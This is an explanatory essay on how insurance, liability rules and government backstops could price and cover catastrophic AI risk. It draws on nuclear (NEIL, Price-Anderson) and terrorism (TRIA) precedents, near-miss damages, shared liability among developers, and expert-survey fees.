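Unless governments stop AI development, someone has to bear the losses that insurers and bond investors refuse to cover. For now, victims bear them first and taxpayers second. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster, so they already insure AI developers for free. Several proposals would make developers pay for some of that protection in advance, and a few would also produce a price that outsiders could learn from.

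### An insurer owned by the developers

Rival developers know much more about AI systems than bond investors do. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. AI developers would pay premiums into it, and it would pay out if one of them caused a catastrophe.

Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American power companies set up in 1980. The cleanup after the Three Mile Island accident cost about $1 billion, and the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. NEIL covers damage to its members' plants, decontamination and the cost of replacement electricity. After very large losses it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, so every member has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. Members must also belong to an industry body that sends engineers from other companies to inspect their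 plants.

Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers reducing accidents involve mutuals. If an ordinary insurer pays for safety research, its competitors can use the results and undercut it. The members of a mutual keep most of the benefit.

This record may not apply to AI. NEIL pays for its members' own losses, which they have good reason to avoid anyway, while an AI mutual would mostly compensate third parties. American nuclear plants also competed much less than AI developers do. A developer might refuse to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model, and the rival might exaggerate the danger to delay its release. Independent inspectors would reduce both problems, but they would know less than the developers' own engineers.

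The pool would also have very few members. If about 95 American reactors shared a $15 billion loss equally, each would owe $158 million. Five AI developers would owe $3 billion each, probably just as the disaster was driving away customers and making it harder to borrow. They could save the money in advance, but at $200 million a year each, it would take 15 years.

Members of a small pool do have better incentives. In a pool of five, each member bears a fifth of any loss it causes, compared with about 1% in a pool of 95. Each also bears a fifth of every other member's losses, so the members would watch each other closely, even though they couldn't spread a large loss very far.

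Differences between the premiums a mutual charges its members could be more informative than bond spreads, because people who build AI systems would help set those premiums. The average premium would be less reliable, since all the members gain from keeping it low and no outsider would check it unless the mutual bought reinsurance. Outsiders might never see either figure, just as the nuclear industry usually keeps its safety ratings private.

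### Three tiers of nuclear liability

Harm to the public from a nuclear accident comes under a different system, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Who pays | Amount | Price in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site | A yearly premium |
| Second | All reactor owners, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total | None |
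| Third | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed sum | None |

Trout and colleagues put the second tier at about $13 billion, which seems to predate an inflation adjustment in 2023. They assign the third tier to the government, but the law doesn't commit the government to a particular sum. It caps the industry's liability at the first two tiers and says Congress will take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public. In 1957 the government promised a fixed amount, $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance, but it withdrew that promise in stages as the second tier grew.

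The first tier solves part of the pricing problem, because insurers charge more for badly run plants. But nobody quotes a price for the second tier, because owners owe the money only after an accident. After almost 70 years, private insurers still price only the first $500 million of a loss that could be hundreds of times larger.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for correlated AI losses and introduce it in stages. The second tier would have the same weakness as the mutual because there are so few large developers. The first tier could work better than it does today if the government shared what it knows. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer networks. Private evaluators can't run those tests, so premiums would reflect information that no investor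 could get elsewhere.

The government could also require security standards or a fee in return for its promise. It has earned modest net revenue from Price-Anderson, according to Trout and colleagues. That is only weak evidence that the nuclear fees were high enough, because no American accident has come close to using up the first two tiers.

The main objection to this design is that capping liability gives developers less reason to prevent damage above the cap. Trout thinks this matters little if the cap is high, because a company facing a $15 billion loss would take much the same precautions as one facing $100 billion. This is plausible for reactors, where small and large releases tend to start with the same failures. But preventing a loss of control over AI might require precautions that do nothing to prevent a $15 billion software fault, and a developer with capped liability would have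 little financial reason to pay for them.

### Terrorism cover after 2001

The American terrorism insurance programme shows what can happen when a government steps in after insurers have left. Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*), typically at no extra charge. After the attacks, the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

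Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses from any attack that the Treasury certifies if total losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

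Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's protection against terrorism losses, although the government can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on policyholders. The price of terrorism cover therefore reflects only the part of the loss that insurers keep. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made businesses less careful.

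The programme was meant to last three years. Congress has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. Both chambers have passed another seven-year extension, but with different thresholds, which they had not reconciled by the end of September (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

Insurers returned to terrorism risk within a few years because the law required them to and the government agreed to cover most of the extreme losses. Bond investors took much longer. Artemis's *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US terrorism risk* describes a $67.5 million deal from 2026, almost 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Similarly, Britain created a terrorism reinsurer in 1993, Pool Re, which sold its first catastrophe bond in 2019.

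The AXA XL bond is only weak evidence that private capital has come back. Its $67.5 million is about 0.2% of what the September 11 attacks cost insurers. That money also covers American hurricanes, so a bad storm could use it up before any attack. The bond pays for terrorism only if the government certifies the attack under the 2002 act, which expires about five months before the bond does unless Congress renews it.

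The bond also doesn't give a separate price for terrorism. It pays a spread of 6% on a combined expected loss of 2.16%, a multiple of 2.8. If investors wanted 2.5 times the expected loss for the hurricane risk, the multiple for terrorism would be about 6 if hurricanes account for 2 percentage points of the expected loss, and about 3.4 if they account for 1.5. Artemis gives only the combined figure, so outsiders can't tell which is closer.

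Official certification could still be useful for AI risk, which nobody has covered with a catastrophe bond, partly because there is no accepted trigger. A government agency with access to a developer's logs could decide whether a disaster qualified, and private contracts could use its decision as the trigger. Investors would have to trust the agency to decide promptly, even when certifying a disaster would embarrass an important domestic company.

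### Making developers buy cover

A backstop increases the supply of cover, but a developer that expects a large disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to buy much. A law could require it to buy more, but no law in force appears to do so. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but none of these three laws requires catastrophe insurance.

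Trout proposes requiring each of the few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers couldn't exclude those events, and developers couldn't meet the requirement through a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google's captive, for example, could charge Google any premium, and the money would stay within the company.

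Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Probably no one would sell limits much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford if anyone would sell it.

Requiring developers to buy insurance that no one sells would amount to banning frontier AI development, which Trout wants to avoid. Under Trout's proposal, the government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it would require insurers to join an association that sold the cover jointly.

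Trout favours a single insurer because it would keep the benefits of its own safety research. But an insurer whose customers cannot go elsewhere faces little pressure to price accurately. The regulator could ask the insurer to publish its loss estimates separately from its premiums, which would give outsiders more information than the premiums alone.

If a developer is liable only when it falls below industry standards, a monopoly insurer can save money by keeping those standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

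Even $2 billion would cover only 2% of a $100 billion disaster. The mandate's main benefit would be having an institution that studies these risks full-time with its own money at stake.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the AI bond proposal, suggests a different way to make developers pay for disasters that would bankrupt them. Courts would award extra damages after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could have become a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues describe the aim as making the developer pay for the expected loss from the disaster that didn't happen.

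In a simple version, the extra damages for each near miss would be

D = q × H ÷ n,

where q is the yearly probability of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do and n is the expected number of near misses a year that reach a court. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a near miss reaches court about once in ten years. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so each near miss should cost the developer $10 billion.

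These damages could put a price on the risk of ruin, which a catastrophe bond's spread leaves out. After a near miss, courts would still work and money would still have value, so an insurer that covered the damages would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. If courts decided that extinction was ten times as likely, the premium would rise tenfold.

However, the premium would reflect the probability that insurers expect courts to use, and judges have no better way to estimate it than anyone else. If the correct probability were 1 in 1,000, the damages would be $100 billion, more than many developers could pay.

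American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for actual harm. If a break-in by an AI model did $5 million of damage, the punitive award would usually have to stay below $50 million, far less than the $10 billion the formula gives. Some states, including California and New York, also don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so there would be no premium to observe. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars would restrict punitive damages, partly to make liability easier to insure.

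Developers would also have a strong motive to hide near misses. Charging them less for incidents they report promptly would help, but the discount would have to be large to outweigh the chance of never being caught.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the other developers should pay the rest. If a developer with $20 billion of assets did $100 billion of damage, the others would owe the remaining $80 billion. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurers. When one fails, its competitors pay its customers' claims.

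A formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue would set each rival's share. Friedman hopes that developers would then monitor each other, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual to spread the new risk. They might need an exemption from competition law to cooperate.

A developer might take more risks if its rivals pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer pay until it has nothing left. Its incentive to be careful would then stay the same, since bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. But Friedman also sees reasons to keep some developers in business. A bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or a more reckless company might buy its technology. In such cases, the rivals' money could be a loan that the developer repays over time.

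A bigger weakness is that the formula relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size much better than its care, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one. The scheme also depends on courts finding the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If the disaster made AI companies in general less valuable, the rivals might not have $80 billion either.

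Shared liability doesn't produce a price by itself, because a formula sets each developer's share of the losses. But it would give developers a reason to buy protection against each other's failures. The premium one developer would pay for cover against a disaster at another would be unusually informative, because the buyer would understand the technology and have money at stake. Competitors might still be too optimistic about a risk they all share.

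### A fee set by surveying experts

All of these arrangements would run out of money before covering the largest losses, and most put no price on extinction. In 2024, Trout proposed that the government insure developers against the risks that private insurers refuse, make the cover compulsory and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Like the advance payments that Soares proposed, the fee could reflect the risk of extinction. It is closer to a tax than to a market price, but it would give developers a reason to reduce the risk. A flat charge wouldn't, so Trout criticises America's oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel.

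The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic funding, in which a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total budget of $16 million. Projects that several developers find useful therefore get the most public money, although four companies could agree to back a project that mainly benefited themselves.

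To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. It would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The score is

ln(xₖ ÷ yₖ) + Σ xⱼ × ln(pⱼ ÷ xⱼ).

Here k is the expert's own answer, xⱼ is the share of experts who chose answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is this expert's prediction of it. The sum runs over all possible answers.

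The first part rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. The group predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and each no scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for an expert who predicted exactly 40%, and about −0.05 for one who predicted 25%.

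People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an expert who privately believes the risk is high will usually expect more yes answers than the rest of the group does. That expert then gets the best expected score by honestly saying yes, as long as the others answer honestly.

The method doesn't require finding out whether a catastrophe happened, which makes it attractive for a question like extinction. For the same reason, it can't show whether the experts are right. If they all overlook the same danger, they can answer honestly, earn good scores and set a fee that is far too low. The Rasmussen report's estimate was presumably honest, but the record soon contradicted it.

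Developers' employees also have a reason to lie that is unrelated to their scores, because lower estimates reduce the fee their employer pays. Suppose the fee is the average estimated probability times $100 billion, and 50 experts all believe the chance is 1 in 1,000. The developer owes $100 million a year. If five of the experts work for the developer and answer zero, it saves $10 million. The rewards for honest answers would have to be worth more than $10 million to the five employees and their employer. Using the median would prevent this, but it would also ignore a well-informed minority who thought the risk was much higher. A large enough group could still agree on a false answer in advance, and the pool of people who understand frontier AI systems is small and closely connected.

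The government could test the experts on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many serious incidents each developer will report next year, and give more weight to those who predict well. That would expose careless or dishonest forecasters within a year or two. It would be a weaker test of their judgement about extinction, because an expert can predict data leaks well and still have no idea how likely a loss of control is. Trout's later work suggests that prediction markets might also help the government set premiums, but that they need considerable work first.
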